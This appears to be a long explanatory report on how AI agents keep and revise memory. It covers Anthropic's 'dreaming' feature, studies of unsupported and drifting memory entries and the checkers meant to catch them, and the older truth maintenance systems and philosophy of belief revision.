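| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 0.26 |

The model that scored lowest without memory gained the most from it, and all three ended with similar scores. One explanation is that much of the difference between the models on this test comes from knowledge about the particular database, which any of them can write down after finding it.

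Unlike the agent that wrote the staging entry, an agent in this test finds out whether it was right before it writes its note. IT之家 reports that stronger models developed a routine of reflecting on a failure, testing an explanation and then recording a rule. Most agents at work don't receive a correct answer after each task, so the gains may be smaller in ordinary use. The scores also measure the agent's answers, not the truth of its notes, so a folder with several false entries could still raise the average if the true ones were useful enough.

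In Anthropic's tests, how much memory helped depended on the model and the instructions, and unverified guesses and old records sometimes got in the way of later work. According to Qubit, more capable Claude models did better when the researchers told them only that they could take notes for future tasks and let them choose what to write. This is some reason to doubt that detailed instructions alone can solve the problem, although a model that chooses well for its own purposes may still leave out what an engineer would need for an audit.

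An agent with memory can also do worse than one without it when facts change. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21 after the facts had changed, while an agent with no memory, and so no outdated entries to rely on, scored 0.31.

### A wiki built from a company's documents

Dreaming can also create new text instead of correcting old notes. Anthropic tried this on about 350,000 internal documents from Stainless, a software company it bought in May 2026. The documents came to about 420 million tokens, enough to fill a million-token context window 420 times. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 wrote, corrected and extended a wiki about the material over 128 successive sessions.

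Anthropic then asked 25 questions and measured what share of the grading criteria the answers met. Using only the wiki, the model met 13% of the criteria after 2 dreaming sessions and 48% after 128, an average gain of about six points each time the number of sessions doubled. The wiki became more useful, but this doesn't show that dreaming made it more accurate, because later sessions also covered more of the documents and an agent can answer more questions from a more complete wiki.

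With a search tool and no wiki, the model met 53% of the criteria, according to both Qubit and Park, so the finished wiki alone was slightly worse than searching the original documents. The model did best with both, at 61%. (IT之家 gives 54% as the figure before the two were combined.) The eight-point gain is equivalent to about two questions out of 25, so another set of questions could easily give a larger or smaller gain. Still, the result is what one would expect if the wiki left out details that a search could recover.

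The benefit also depended on the kind of question. In a test on merger and acquisition documents, Portfolio reports that Claude answered 87% of questions correctly with its wiki and 73% by searching the documents directly. These questions required connecting several sources, and a wiki can already contain those connections. In another task, where the agent could usually find the answer in a single document, Park reports no clear benefit from the wiki.

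Using the wiki with search saved about 20,000 tokens per question on the Stainless documents, but Anthropic first needed 128 sessions to build it. If each session processed a million tokens, a figure assumed only for illustration, the wiki would have to answer 6,400 questions to save as many tokens as those sessions used. A large company might ask that many questions in a few weeks, but a small team might never ask that many.

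Anthropic advises focusing this effort where errors do the most harm. It recommends checking notes more often when they go out of date quickly or when agents use them often. It also recommends taking particular care with the text that every session loads at the start, because a mistake there affects every later task. Codex, by contrast, treats frequent use as a reason to keep a note.

### How dreaming works in Managed Agents

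Claude Managed Agents is a service in which Anthropic runs agents for developers, so they don't have to build the surrounding software themselves. According to Horne's *Claude’s latest AI trick sounds weirdly human* (2026), Anthropic announced a feature for it called dreaming on 6 May 2026. The feature launched as a research preview for developers Anthropic had given access (Techzine, *Anthropic introduces "dreaming" for Claude Managed Agents*).

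The agents keep their notes in a memory store, a collection of files that several agents can share. Anthropic calls each file a memory, and each has its own path. Both agents and developers can read and edit memories. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* states that every change creates an immutable memory version. If an agent changes "one write timed out" to "the staging database rejects writes", the old wording stays in the history and a developer can restore it. Claude Code's auto memory has no documented equivalent.

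A dream takes in a memory store and the transcripts of past sessions. Anthropic's *Agents that remember* (2026), a workshop for developers, describes the process as consolidating past transcripts in batches. According to notes on the workshop from the website A2X, a separate agent handles each session, and these agents remove duplicates, check facts, fill gaps and build an index. The result goes into a new store, leaving the original unchanged. Developers decide how often to run dreams and whether to review the changes before applying them.

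A review could work well for the staging entry. A developer comparing the two stores would see that the old one contained "the staging database rejects writes" and the new one "one write to staging timed out on 5 October; not confirmed". The change would be a sign that something was wrong with the original. With automatic updates, agents would start using the new line without anyone checking it against the old one, which is fine if the dreaming model is right but otherwise leaves a new false belief in place.

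Notes can be corrected this way only if the transcript still exists. i-SCOOP, a technology website, describes the session log in Managed Agents as durable and separate from both the memory store and the software that runs the agent. That makes it more useful for correcting notes than Claude Code's short-lived transcripts.

### From a rewritten entry back to its source

An engineer who doubts a rewritten entry needs to know which part of which transcript led to it. Techzine, Horne and A2X describe dreaming but don't mention a link from entries back to transcripts. The version history helps trace an entry's origin by showing how its wording changed, but it doesn't show whether anything supports the new wording.

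The difference matters more after a dream than after an ordinary edit. If an agent writes the staging entry during Monday's session, the time of the edit is a good clue to the right transcript. But if the entry first appears during a Sunday dream that reviewed sixty sessions, the time identifies only the dream, and the engineer may have to search all sixty transcripts. People can also edit the store, so the engineer would also need to know whether an agent, a dream or a colleague made the change.

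A model could solve much of this by writing the session and step number into the entry itself. Park notes that the upper layers of Anthropic's design can hold a short description and the location of the underlying material. But if the location is written as ordinary text, a later dream could drop it when shortening the entry. Software that stored the location separately and copied it to each new version of the entry would be safer.

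Separate output stores can also split an entry's history. The new store would contain the corrected line, while the old wording and its versions would remain in the old store. A developer can archive the old store, which makes it read-only. Deleting it instead also deletes its memories and all their versions, according to i-SCOOP. The corrected staging entry would then look like a new note, and an engineer would have no sign that agents had spent a week acting on a different one.

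## Four hundred memories checked against their histories

*Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) compared 400 memory entries with the conversations they came from, as a model did for Claude's single note about the Pokémon Center. Language models had written the entries from long conversations, and nobody had edited them. Liu and Zhao found that about one entry in five lacked adequate support in the conversation up to the point where it was written. They also asked models to decide which entries to store, and the models accepted most of the unsupported ones.

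Liu and Zhao call their method DerivAudit because it assumes an entry should be derivable from earlier text. It tests whether that text supports the entry, but not what caused the entry.

### The conversations

Half the entries come from LoCoMo and half from HaluMem-Medium, two public test sets for memory systems. LoCoMo conversations average 600 turns and 16,000 tokens over up to 32 sessions, according to *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026). *Hippocampus* (2026) reports that two language-model agents write the dialogue from invented personalities and a timeline of events, and people then correct inconsistencies.

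For *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) invented 20 users whose jobs, health and tastes change over the years, and generated about 160,000 tokens of conversation between each user and an AI assistant. As a test, the assistant sometimes mentions a false memory about the user, who neither confirms nor denies it. A good memory system should leave it out. Human annotators checked 700 sessions and rated 95.7% of the reference memories and questions as correct.

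Liu and Zhao call their entries natural because models wrote them in the ordinary way, without planted errors. But the conversations are artificial and concern hobbies, jobs and friends, so an agent that takes notes on error messages and test results might make mistakes at a different rate.

### What it takes to support an entry

One sentence can make several claims. Liu and Zhao give the example "The user moved to Boston because of the new job." To support it, a conversation has to establish that the user moved to Boston, that the user has a new job, and that the job was the reason for the move. They call each of these requirements a semantic obligation. If O(m) is the set of obligations in an entry m, and E is the evidence, then

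Y(m, E) = 1 if E supports every obligation in O(m), and 0 otherwise.

Evidence for the move and the job therefore isn't enough. The word "because" needs its own support.

The entry "the staging database rejects writes" needs evidence for at least two claims: that the database refused a write, and that it refuses writes generally, not just for one table or account. Forty permission errors and the administrator's reply support both claims, while a single timeout supports neither.

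Two instances of a model separately judged whether each obligation was clear enough to be true or false, whether any of the passages established it, and whether any established the opposite. Fixed rules then turned the answers into one of four labels: supported, contradicted, insufficient evidence or ambiguous. Because the instances considered the opposite as its own question, they did not have to treat missing evidence as evidence against a claim. Where they disagreed, another model instance decided without knowing which of them had given which answer.

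Models thus did most of the labeling. Human reviewers agreed with 96.0% of the labels in a sample. Of the 391 entries that received a definite label, Liu and Zhao classed 78, or about 20%, as unsupported or contradicted. An error rate of 4% would affect about 16 of the 391 entries. Even if all the errors ran in one direction, the share classed as unsupported or contradicted would stay between about 16% and 24%.

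### Citations that were too narrow

The models that wrote the entries also cited passages from the conversation. Liu and Zhao first judged each entry on those citations alone. They then added up to 12 earlier passages found with BM25, a keyword search that gives more weight to rare words, capping the total at 16. The annotators saw the passages in chronological order and could not tell which ones the model had cited. Liu and Zhao excluded anything said after the entry was written. They also did not count older memory entries as independent evidence, since these could repeat the same mistake.

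| | LoCoMo | HaluMem-Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 200 | 200 |
| Supported by the citations | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| Citations insufficient | 42.5% | 51.0% |
| Share of those rescued by the wider history | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| Supported by the wider history | 79.5% | 77.0% |

An inadequate citation was therefore a poor sign that an entry was wrong. Deleting every entry with inadequate citations would remove about three supported entries for every two others.

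Between 17% and 21% of entries remained unsupported after the search. The true figure could be lower, because a keyword search can miss a passage that states the same fact in different words. Liu and Zhao counted some failures as unresolved when the search had reached its limit, but this rule can't catch every passage the search missed.

More evidence can also expose a mistake. One entry stated that Tim "has been learning to play the violin for about four months". In the conversation, Tim said that he was learning the violin and, separately, that he had been playing the piano for about four months. The annotators accepted the entry when they saw only the citations and rejected it when they saw the wider history.

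DerivAudit can show that a passage in session three supports an entry from session nine, but not whether the writer relied on that passage or guessed correctly.

### From a plan to a fact

Many of the unsupported entries are close to something the conversation does support. In one HaluMem conversation, Sharon Brown hopes to establish a sports academy. Elsewhere, the conversation describes her social network as supportive in general, without tying that support to the academy. The model wrote that she is actively building the academy and that her network supports her in doing so.

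Another writer recorded that a man had already made body modifications to his car, when he was only learning about them. A third recorded a musician's continuing collaboration with Frank Ocean as a new one. A quick reader could accept any of these entries because the people and topics are all correct.

The same kind of error turned Monday's timeout into a rejection. An agent that reads about Sharon's academy might offer to help her hire coaches, even though she may not have found a building yet.

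### Checkers that admit most unsupported entries

A developer can try to catch such errors by having a model check each entry before storing it. Liu and Zhao tested this on the 391 entries with definite labels, using Qwen3-30B, Gemma-4-31B and Llama-3.3-70B. Each model judged the entry as a whole, first from the writer's citations and then with the wider history. In a further test, it had the wider history and a list of the entry's obligations.

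| Model | Check | Unsupported entries admitted | Supported entries kept | Rescued entries kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Citations only | 84.6% | 90.4% | 82.1% |
| Qwen | Wider history | 80.8% | 90.1% | 93.8% |
| Qwen | Wider history and obligations | 76.9% | 90.7% | 92.9% |
| Gemma | Citations only | 66.7% | 83.7% | 58.0% |
| Gemma | Wider history | 76.9% | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| Gemma | Wider history and obligations | 59.0% | 93.9% | 92.0% |
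| Llama | Citations only | 83.3% | 94.6% | 85.7% |
| Llama | Wider history | 89.7% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| Llama | Wider history and obligations | 88.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |

The wider history helped all three models keep the rescued entries, but it also made Gemma and Llama admit more of the unsupported ones. Even with the list of obligations, the models admitted 59% to 89% of unsupported entries.

With no check, about 20% of the 391 entries in the store would be unsupported. The most effective check, Gemma's with obligations, would still leave 13.5% of the resulting store unsupported, and the least effective would leave about 19%.

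The comparisons are more reliable within a model than between models. Liu and Zhao tuned the score at which Qwen admitted an entry, but used plain yes-or-no decisions for Gemma and Llama because their scores were too extreme. There were also few unsupported entries, so Qwen's improvement from 84.6% to 76.9% amounts to six entries and could easily be chance (p = 0.24).

### Two checks that must fail

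Some checks fail however capable the model is. Liu and Zhao prove two simple results of this kind.

The paper's Proposition 1 concerns a checker that scores each passage separately and uses the best score. Such a checker will reject a valid entry that depends on two passages together if neither is convincing alone. Take the entry "Ana will miss the budget review." One passage gives the date of the review as Tuesday, and another reports that Ana is away until Thursday. If the passages score 0.4 and 0.5 and the checker requires 0.7, it rejects the entry. A checker that reads both passages together can accept it. Such entries are fairly common. Among entries that the writer's citations supported, 25 of 107 in LoCoMo and 14 of 94 in HaluMem-Medium needed several passages together.

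Lemma 1 concerns the information the checker has about the entry. Suppose software splits each entry into separate facts before checking it. "The user took a new job and moved to Boston" and "The user moved to Boston because of a new job" can become the same two facts, the job and the move, which leaves out the "because". If the checker receives only those facts and the same evidence, it must give both entries the same score, even if the conversation supports only the first.

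The staging entry lost information in a similar way, except that there two histories became one sentence and here two sentences become one list.

Liu and Zhao saw the effect in 512 constructed examples. Qwen detected 16.5% of unsupported relations when it checked facts separately and 60.8% when it judged the whole entry. For Gemma, the figures were 0% and 93.7%. Writing out the links between facts worked well for Qwen, which detected 59.5% of unsupported relations and kept 94.9% of the valid entries that needed several passages. With the same format, Gemma rejected all 39 of those valid entries. A developer would therefore need to test a format on the model that will use it.

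### The distributed-evidence paradox

A checker can recognise many valid entries only by combining passages. But true passages about the right topics can also make a false combination look convincing. Liu and Zhao call this the distributed-evidence paradox.

The study used 70 sets of examples, each with a valid and an invalid memory entry. The evidence was either in one place or spread through the conversation, with neutral text added to keep the total length similar. In the invalid cases, the passages supported the separate facts but not the relation between them. When the evidence was spread out, Qwen caught only 8.6% of invalid entries when it judged each entry as a whole, and 11.4% when it used a list of obligations.

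Two controls count against the explanation that Qwen overlooked evidence in a long text. When Liu and Zhao removed every passage or group of passages that was enough to support a valid entry, Qwen changed 88% to 100% of its decisions to rejection, so its earlier decisions had relied on that evidence.

For the other control, they kept the invalid entries but replaced the plausible passages with irrelevant text of the same length in the same places. Qwen had accepted between 65% and 88% of the invalid entries with the plausible passages, depending on the type of check, but accepted between 0% and 10% with the irrelevant text. For the Boston entry, this would mean accepting "because" after reading about a job and a move, but rejecting it after reading about dinner plans. The model seems to treat evidence for the parts of an entry as evidence for the relation between them.

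Breaking the check into more detail created a different problem. Liu and Zhao took entries that the history supported and asked the models to check two or four additional details, all true. They kept the entry and its evidence the same.

| Model | Accepted with no additions | Accepted with two | Accepted with four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99.4% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| Gemma | 93.3% | 12.1% | 2.6% |
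| Llama | 97.4% | Not tested | 35.5% |

Qwen's decisions barely changed, although the median odds it gave to "yes" over "no" fell by a factor of about 2,200 with four additions. The odds had been so high at first that Qwen usually still accepted the entry.

Liu and Zhao call this accumulated verification noise, meaning that each extra check gives the model another chance to doubt a valid entry. Part of the fall may have another cause. Liu and Zhao took the extra details from other entries in the same conversation but kept the evidence unchanged. If that evidence lacked the passages behind the new details, a model had some reason to answer no. Repeating the experiment with those passages included would show how much of the effect is noise.

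### Planted errors are easier to catch

Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, report more encouraging results for checking entries before they are stored. Their system asks a model to rate five times, from 0 to 1, how strongly the source supports a new entry, and stores the entry if the average rating is at least 0.7.

Zhang and Li tested the check on sets of candidate facts, half of which were false. On short, clear texts, it reduced the false share of stored facts from 50% to 1.2% and kept every true fact. On conversations from LoCoMo, the false share fell only to 34.1%, and the check rejected 42% of the true facts. Zhang and Li attribute these rejections to facts that were only implied or were spread over many turns. Liu and Zhao's experiments had trouble with the same kind of evidence.

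By those figures, the check admitted about 30% of the false facts from LoCoMo, far fewer than Liu and Zhao's checkers did. The kind of error probably explains part of the difference. Zhang and Li made each false fact by changing one detail, such as having a woman move from Germany instead of Sweden. They also put the correct fact in memory first, so the checker could find a direct conflict. There was no conflicting fact to find for Sharon's academy, where the writer had overstated a hope.

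Llama-3.3-70B had the best balance between stopping false facts and keeping true ones in Zhang and Li's LoCoMo test, but in Liu and Zhao's study it admitted the most unsupported entries once it had the wider history. Although the two studies set up their checks differently, a developer who tested a checker only on planted errors could easily overestimate how well it would do on real ones.

Asking the model ten times instead of once improved precision on Zhang and Li's short texts by at most two percentage points. If a model consistently mistakes two true facts for a connection between them, asking again will usually produce the same mistake.

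Agents that use tools may have better evidence. *MemGuard* (2026) describes a checker that considers error messages, test output and exit codes (the numbers programs use to signal success or failure) before an experience enters memory. The checker stores its confidence with each entry so that later agents can give less weight to doubtful ones. Its evidence would include a timeout, but the model would still have to distinguish that from a refusal.

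Some evidence also favors checking early. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed 346 planted errors through four models that worked on a text one after another. A GPT-4o checker caught 72% of the errors at the first stage and about 51% at the last. The largest drop came when the second model turned plain numbers into new calculations, because the checker then had to work backwards to find the original error.

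### What repeated rewriting does

An entry can also change after it is stored. Liu and Zhao had models extract entries and then consolidate them over several rounds. They measured how often an entry changed the recorded time of an event, and how often it changed the event's recorded status as planned, uncertain or complete.

| Model | Change | After extraction | After round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Time of the event | 8.4% | 69.7% |
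| Gemma | Planned, uncertain or complete | 15.8% | 78.1% |
| Qwen | Time of the event | 7.0% | 91.1% |
| Qwen | Planned, uncertain or complete | 12.0% | 92.6% |

If Monday's agent had written "one write timed out on Monday; staging may be read-only", a first rewrite could change "may be" to "is", and a second could drop the timeout. The memory would then be "staging is read-only", though each change was small.

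These figures don't show how much of the drift came from repeated rewriting, because the entries under study, the writers' settings and the number of passages they cited also varied between rounds. For example, a later round may have contained entries that were harder to preserve.

A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence that the way models rewrite memory can do harm. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, started with 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without notes. They gave it the correct solutions and asked it to write general lessons from them. The model still solved every puzzle when it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, but only 52.6% by the tenth round when it updated the lessons after each puzzle. Both cases used the same correct solutions, so the difference came from how the model consolidated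 them.

One reason, they suggest, is that models drop the conditions under which a lesson applies and then use it on the wrong problems. They also found that agents often did as well with records of past attempts as with lessons drawn from those attempts. When they let four coding agents manage their own notes over 400 steps, all four improved at first and then declined. By the end, two did worse than without notes, one did the same, and Claude Sonnet 5 still did better.

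This experiment measured whether the notes helped, whereas Liu and Zhao measured whether the wording had changed. A false note can be harmless if no task depends on it, and a true lesson can cause failures if the agent applies it in the wrong place. Both studies still suggest that discarding the original record after a rewrite is dangerous. Anthropic avoided this danger with its Stainless wiki by keeping the documents.

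Developers can compare a rewrite with the old entries before accepting it. *MEMOIR* (2026) includes an instruction for a model to search hard for any fact, date or qualifier that a merged entry has lost. This could catch a missing "may" or "on Monday", but the model would also have to look for added claims to catch "actively building".

### What happens when an agent uses the entry

To measure the effect of a bad entry, Liu and Zhao gave a model the correct entry, a distorted version or no entry, and kept the rest of its context the same. They used 39 pairs of entries and asked questions whose answers depended on the entries.

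Compared with the correct entry, a distorted entry raised the failure rate by 83.8 percentage points for Qwen, 92.2 for Llama and 93.0 for Gemma. Removing the entry raised it by 92.8, 94.9 and 99.5 points. That increase is unsurprising, since Liu and Zhao chose questions that only the missing entry could answer. The distortion results are more informative because they show that the models nearly always relied on the false version.

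These models could not open the original conversation or test the entry. An agent that routinely checked important entries would presumably fail less often.

A strict checker isn't necessarily safer. It prevents some failures by rejecting unsupported entries, but it can also reject true facts that an agent might need. Zhang and Li's check rejected 42% of true facts on LoCoMo.

### Where errors enter

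Chen and colleagues used HaluMem to test several commercial and open-source memory systems at three points: when they extracted facts from a conversation, when they updated old entries, and when a model answered questions using the resulting memories.

Most of the systems missed more than half of the facts they should have recorded. On HaluMem-Medium, they captured between 15% and 74%, and the entries they extracted scored between 32% and 62% for accuracy. Most did even worse on updates. The systems made the correct change in 5% to 62% of cases, and nearly all the failures were omissions. Chen and colleagues explain that a system can't update a fact it never recorded. The model answered between 35% and 67% of questions correctly, and systems that extracted more facts generally did better.

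MemOS had the highest score for capturing facts, but it also recorded 55% of the false statements that the assistant had planted. Memobase recorded only 19% of the false statements, but it also missed most of the true facts. (HaluMem and the paper that introduced MemOS share several authors.) HaluMem's accuracy scores look worse than Liu and Zhao's finding that the history supported 77% of entries from the same conversations, but we can't compare the rates directly because the two studies used different systems to write the memories and different scoring rules.

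HaluMem emphasizes extraction partly because it did not score retrieval, the search for relevant entries, as a separate source of error. Chen and colleagues made that choice because retrieval rarely involves generating new text. Studies that did measure retrieval found that it matters a great deal.

*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested four memory systems and traced most failures to summarising or retrieval. In one example, a character named Thorne builds clockwork machines only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The stored entries mentioned the machines and a motivation chart but left out the minimum of 8, so a model could not say with confidence whether he would start one at 5. When Garg and colleagues spread a rule like this over three separate sentences, all four systems tended to lose or alter important details. Giving the systems a stronger model helped little.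 Storing the conversations word for word removed the summarising errors but made it harder to find all the facts a question required.

Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) went further towards finding the cause of each wrong answer. In *MemDoctor*, they replaced the output of one stage at a time with a correct version and checked whether the answer became correct. Of the 394 failures they could trace, 34% began in retrieval, 18% in writing and 10% in updating. In the remaining 38%, the model had the evidence it needed and still answered incorrectly. Their system was small and handled images as well as text, so the proportions may differ in other systems.

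Writing and updating accounted for only 28% of those failures, but the errors they introduce are particularly hard to trace. When Jiang and colleagues planted errors in the store, the errors often reached the answer looking like ordinary evidence. They did the most damage when no other entry held the correct fact. An engineer who checked the answer only against the entry it quoted would find nothing wrong. To see that the entry was false, the engineer would have to go back to the original conversation.

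## Truth maintenance systems and beliefs that outlive their evidence

The entries that Liu and Zhao checked were plain sentences with, at best, a citation attached. In the 1970s, AI researchers built programs that also recorded which beliefs each conclusion rested on. When one of those beliefs turned out to be false, the program could find everything that depended on it and withdraw that too. Researchers called the part that kept these records a truth maintenance system, or TMS. A TMS doesn't check whether anything is true, so a later name, reason maintenance, describes it better.

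### Doyle's system

Jon Doyle of MIT published the best-known early TMS in 1979. His design divides a reasoning program into a problem solver, which holds the subject knowledge and draws conclusions, and the TMS. The problem solver passes each conclusion to the TMS with the beliefs it used, and the TMS works out which beliefs currently have adequate reasons. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) explains that the TMS treats every belief as a bare symbol. It can't distinguish a sentence about a database from one about the weather.

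Each belief has a node, and each node can have several justifications. The simplest kind of justification consists of an in-list of nodes that the system must believe for the justification to hold and an out-list of nodes that it must not believe. A node is "in" if at least one of its justifications holds and "out" if none does. When a node is out, the system has no valid reason for the belief, but it doesn't necessarily believe the opposite.

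The out-list lets a program draw a conclusion by default and give it up later. Monday's agent reasoned this way when it saw a timeout, had no sign of a network fault, and concluded that the staging database rejected writes. The table extends that example to six beliefs. It includes the last one because the local copy is too small to show how the change performs on a full-sized table.

| Belief | Justification | Monday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
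|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T: one write to staging timed out | Premise | In | In | In | In |
| N: the network was faulty on Monday | None until Wednesday | Out | In | In | In |
| A: the administrator has closed staging | Thursday only | Out | Out | In | Out |
| R: staging rejects writes | T in and N out; or A in | In | Out | In | Out |
| L: tests must run on a local copy | R in | In | Out | In | Out |
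| D: the release needs a separate load test | L in | In | Out | In | Out |

1. On Monday, T is a premise, which has a justification with two empty lists, so it is in. N and A have no justifications and are out. With T in and N out, R is in, and L and D follow.
2. On Wednesday, an engineer finds a log of a network fault on Monday morning, and N becomes a premise. R's justification from the timeout no longer holds, and its other justification needs A. R goes out and takes L and D with it. T stays in, because the write did time out.
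3. On Thursday, the administrator writes that the database is closed for an audit. A comes in, so R has a valid reason again, and L and D return. The problem solver doesn't have to repeat any of its reasoning, because the TMS has kept the links between the beliefs.
4. On Friday, the administrator apologises for having meant a different database. The problem solver withdraws the premise A, and R, L and D go out once more.

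In a memory file, R, L and D would be three separate lines. If an engineer deleted "staging rejects writes" on Friday, the agent would keep running its tests on a local copy and planning a load test, and nothing in the file would show that the other two lines had lost their basis. A TMS would also have handled the case in Wang and colleagues' simulation, where a library's verified status depended on a signing key. If the verdict's justification had included the key's validity on its in-list, revoking the key would have withdrawn the verdict.

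Relabelling takes more care than checking each belief against its neighbours, because beliefs can support each other in a circle. Suppose that on Thursday the agent also noticed that the team was testing on a local copy and inferred that staging must be closed. R would then have a third justification, with L on its in-list. After Friday's withdrawal, R and L would each have a reason as long as the other was in. Doyle's system requires well-founded support, which means a chain of reasons can't pass through the belief it is meant to support, so the TMS marks both beliefs as out. An agent that rereads its own notes can easily create such a circle, and an ordinary memory file has no mechanism for detecting it.

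The TMS also repairs contradictions. Suppose that on Tuesday, with R resting on the timeout alone, a colleague reports that a write to staging went through on Monday morning. The problem solver marks the report and R as contradictory. The TMS traces R back to the default behind it and removes the contradiction by adding a justification for something on R's out-list. The only entry there is N, the network fault, so N comes in and R goes out. The stored beliefs are consistent again, but they now include a network fault that nobody has checked. If the out-list had also included a locked table, the TMS would have had to choose which of the two to justify.

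For an auditor, the main advantage of a TMS is that the recorded justifications show where a belief came from and determine whether the system still holds it. R is in as long as at least one justification holds, and it goes out when none does. But the TMS accepts any justification the problem solver sends, including "one timeout, so staging rejects writes". The problem solver or the engineer still has to judge whether a timeout is good enough evidence for a refusal.

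### De Kleer's sets of assumptions

De Kleer, at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, wrote programs that looked for faults in electronic circuits. They assume that each component works, predict what the instruments should show, and look for conflicts with the measurements. This requires considering many incompatible explanations together. Doyle's system holds only one consistent set of beliefs at a time, so it has to switch back and forth to compare two explanations.

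De Kleer's assumption-based TMS, or ATMS, labels each belief with the sets of assumptions under which it would hold. He calls a set of assumptions an environment. If J is the collection of all recorded justifications, a belief n holds in an environment E when

E, J ⊢ n,

that is, when n follows logically from the assumptions in E and the justifications in J. The label of n lists the smallest consistent environments in which it holds. A larger environment adds nothing, since n also holds in every consistent environment that contains a smaller one.

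Suppose the timeout shows that staging rejects writes if we assume that the network was sound (F) and the table was unlocked (U). Suppose a message from the administrator also shows it, if we assume that the message refers to staging (M). The label is then

R: {F, U}, {M}.

A colleague has a log of a successful write from the same morning. The belief that staging accepted writes depends on the assumption that this log comes from staging (C), so the belief has the label {C}. The two beliefs contradict each other, so the ATMS records {F, U, C} and {M, C} as nogoods, de Kleer's term for sets of assumptions that can't all be true. The system keeps both beliefs and continues to reason from each, but never from both together.

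Now the engineer confirms that the colleague's log came from staging. C needs no further assumption, and the nogoods shrink to {F, U} and {M}. Both environments in R's label are now contradictory, so the label is empty and the belief is out. The ATMS has also narrowed down the mistake, which is more useful to an engineer than a deleted line. The administrator's message was about something else, and either the network was faulty or another process had locked the table.

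The drawback is the size of the labels. With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible environments, though most problems need only a few of them. A label can grow quickly when a conclusion depends on several things that each have alternative support. Suppose a release depends on 20 checks, and each check has its own pair of assumptions, either of which would establish it. An environment that supports the release needs one assumption per check, so the 40 assumptions give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, environments. None contains another, so the ATMS can't discard any as redundant.

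De Kleer argues that such cases are hard to construct by accident and that the method is practical with 1,000 assumptions, because contradictions usually show up in small sets and rule out most of the larger ones. Provan (1988) proves that, for almost all logical formulas, finding the smallest supporting sets takes time exponential in the number of assumptions. The two claims are compatible because the problems engineers set are a tiny and unusually orderly part of all possible formulas. *Focusing ATMS Problem-Solving* uses a cost function to decide which environments to examine. The search grows only polynomially with the number of assumptions, even when the full label is exponential, but it can't list every environment in such a label.

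Withdrawing a reason also takes a lot of computation in an ATMS, because deleting one justification can affect every label. De Kleer recommends attaching an extra assumption, such as "Monday's error log is reliable", to any justification that might fail. To withdraw the justification, the problem solver marks that assumption as contradictory, which leaves the justification on record but stops it from supporting anything.

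### Harman's case against keeping reasons

Some philosophers thought this record-keeping was a mistake in principle. Doyle's *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (1992) describes two approaches. On the foundations approach, a rational agent holds a belief if and only if it has a satisfactory reason for it, so it drops the belief when it loses the reason. On the coherence approach, a belief's origin doesn't matter, only how well it fits with the agent's other beliefs. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors drew the same contrast and favoured coherence.

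In *Change in View*, Harman (1986) gives the best-known argument for doing without stored reasons. People forget how they learned most of what they know. Many who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia couldn't name the teacher, book or map that told them. If rationality required people to drop every belief whose justification they had lost, they would have to drop almost everything, including a great deal that is true. They shouldn't try to keep the justifications either, because the records would fill the mind's limited room. Harman's general rule is that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities".

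In his view, people should give up a belief when they learn that their grounds for it were no good, but not merely because they can't remember any grounds. Someone who demanded a justification for every belief before relying on it would treat forgetting the grounds the same as finding out they were bad.

Evidence on agents supports this position. In Liu and Zhao's study, most entries with inadequate citations had support elsewhere in the conversation. The ATMS also gives Harman a stronger argument than the one from limited storage, because for some beliefs a complete list of supporting assumptions would be too long for any computer.

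The coherence approach also has a mathematical form, the AGM theory, which Carlos Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985 and which is named after their initials. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set K that contains everything that follows from them. K ∗ p is the set after the agent accepts a new belief p. The theory gives postulates that any rational revision should satisfy. For instance, the new set must contain p, it must be consistent unless p is self-contradictory, and if p conflicts with nothing in K, the agent must keep every belief in K.

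The belief set K contains no justifications. If a revision can go several ways, an ordering called entrenchment decides which beliefs the agent gives up first. Suppose an agent believes that staging rejects writes (R) and that tests must run on a local copy (L). When it learns that R is false, this doesn't contradict L, so consistency alone doesn't force the agent to drop L.

A coherence theorist can answer that the ordering handles this. In the standard construction, the agent keeps L only if it is surer that at least one of R and L is true than that R is true. If L rests entirely on R, the agent is no surer, so it gives up L. This works, but somebody has to supply an ordering that reflects which beliefs rest on which, and has to track changes in those relations to keep the ordering correct as evidence arrives, so much of the record-keeping moves into the ordering.

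According to Millgram (1991), in *Harman's hardness arguments*, Harman reasons that one of two methods is too hard, so the other must be the rational one. Millgram uses this to illustrate the pitfalls of such reasoning. The easier method may still be a bad one, and what is too hard depends on who has to do it. This gap matters more for software, because a person has to keep reasons in the same head as beliefs, but an agent's transcripts can stay on disk. Harman's case for short working notes therefore gives no reason to delete the transcripts. *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) disputes Harman's rule against clutter itself.

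### What happened when researchers withdrew the evidence

People who don't track their reasons may not notice which beliefs to drop when a reason no longer holds. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) tested this at Stanford University with 60 high-school students and then 144 undergraduates, all female.

In the first experiment, participants tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones. According to *The power of first impressions* (Bremner and Bremner, 2023), the notes were on 25 cards, and an administrator told participants beforehand that the average score was about 16. The researchers then gave participants false scores, telling them at random that they had done well or badly.

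Afterwards, the experimenters explained that the scores were invented and unrelated to the participants' answers. Participants who had been told they did well still rated their ability higher than those who had been told they did badly, even though they understood that the scores were fictitious.

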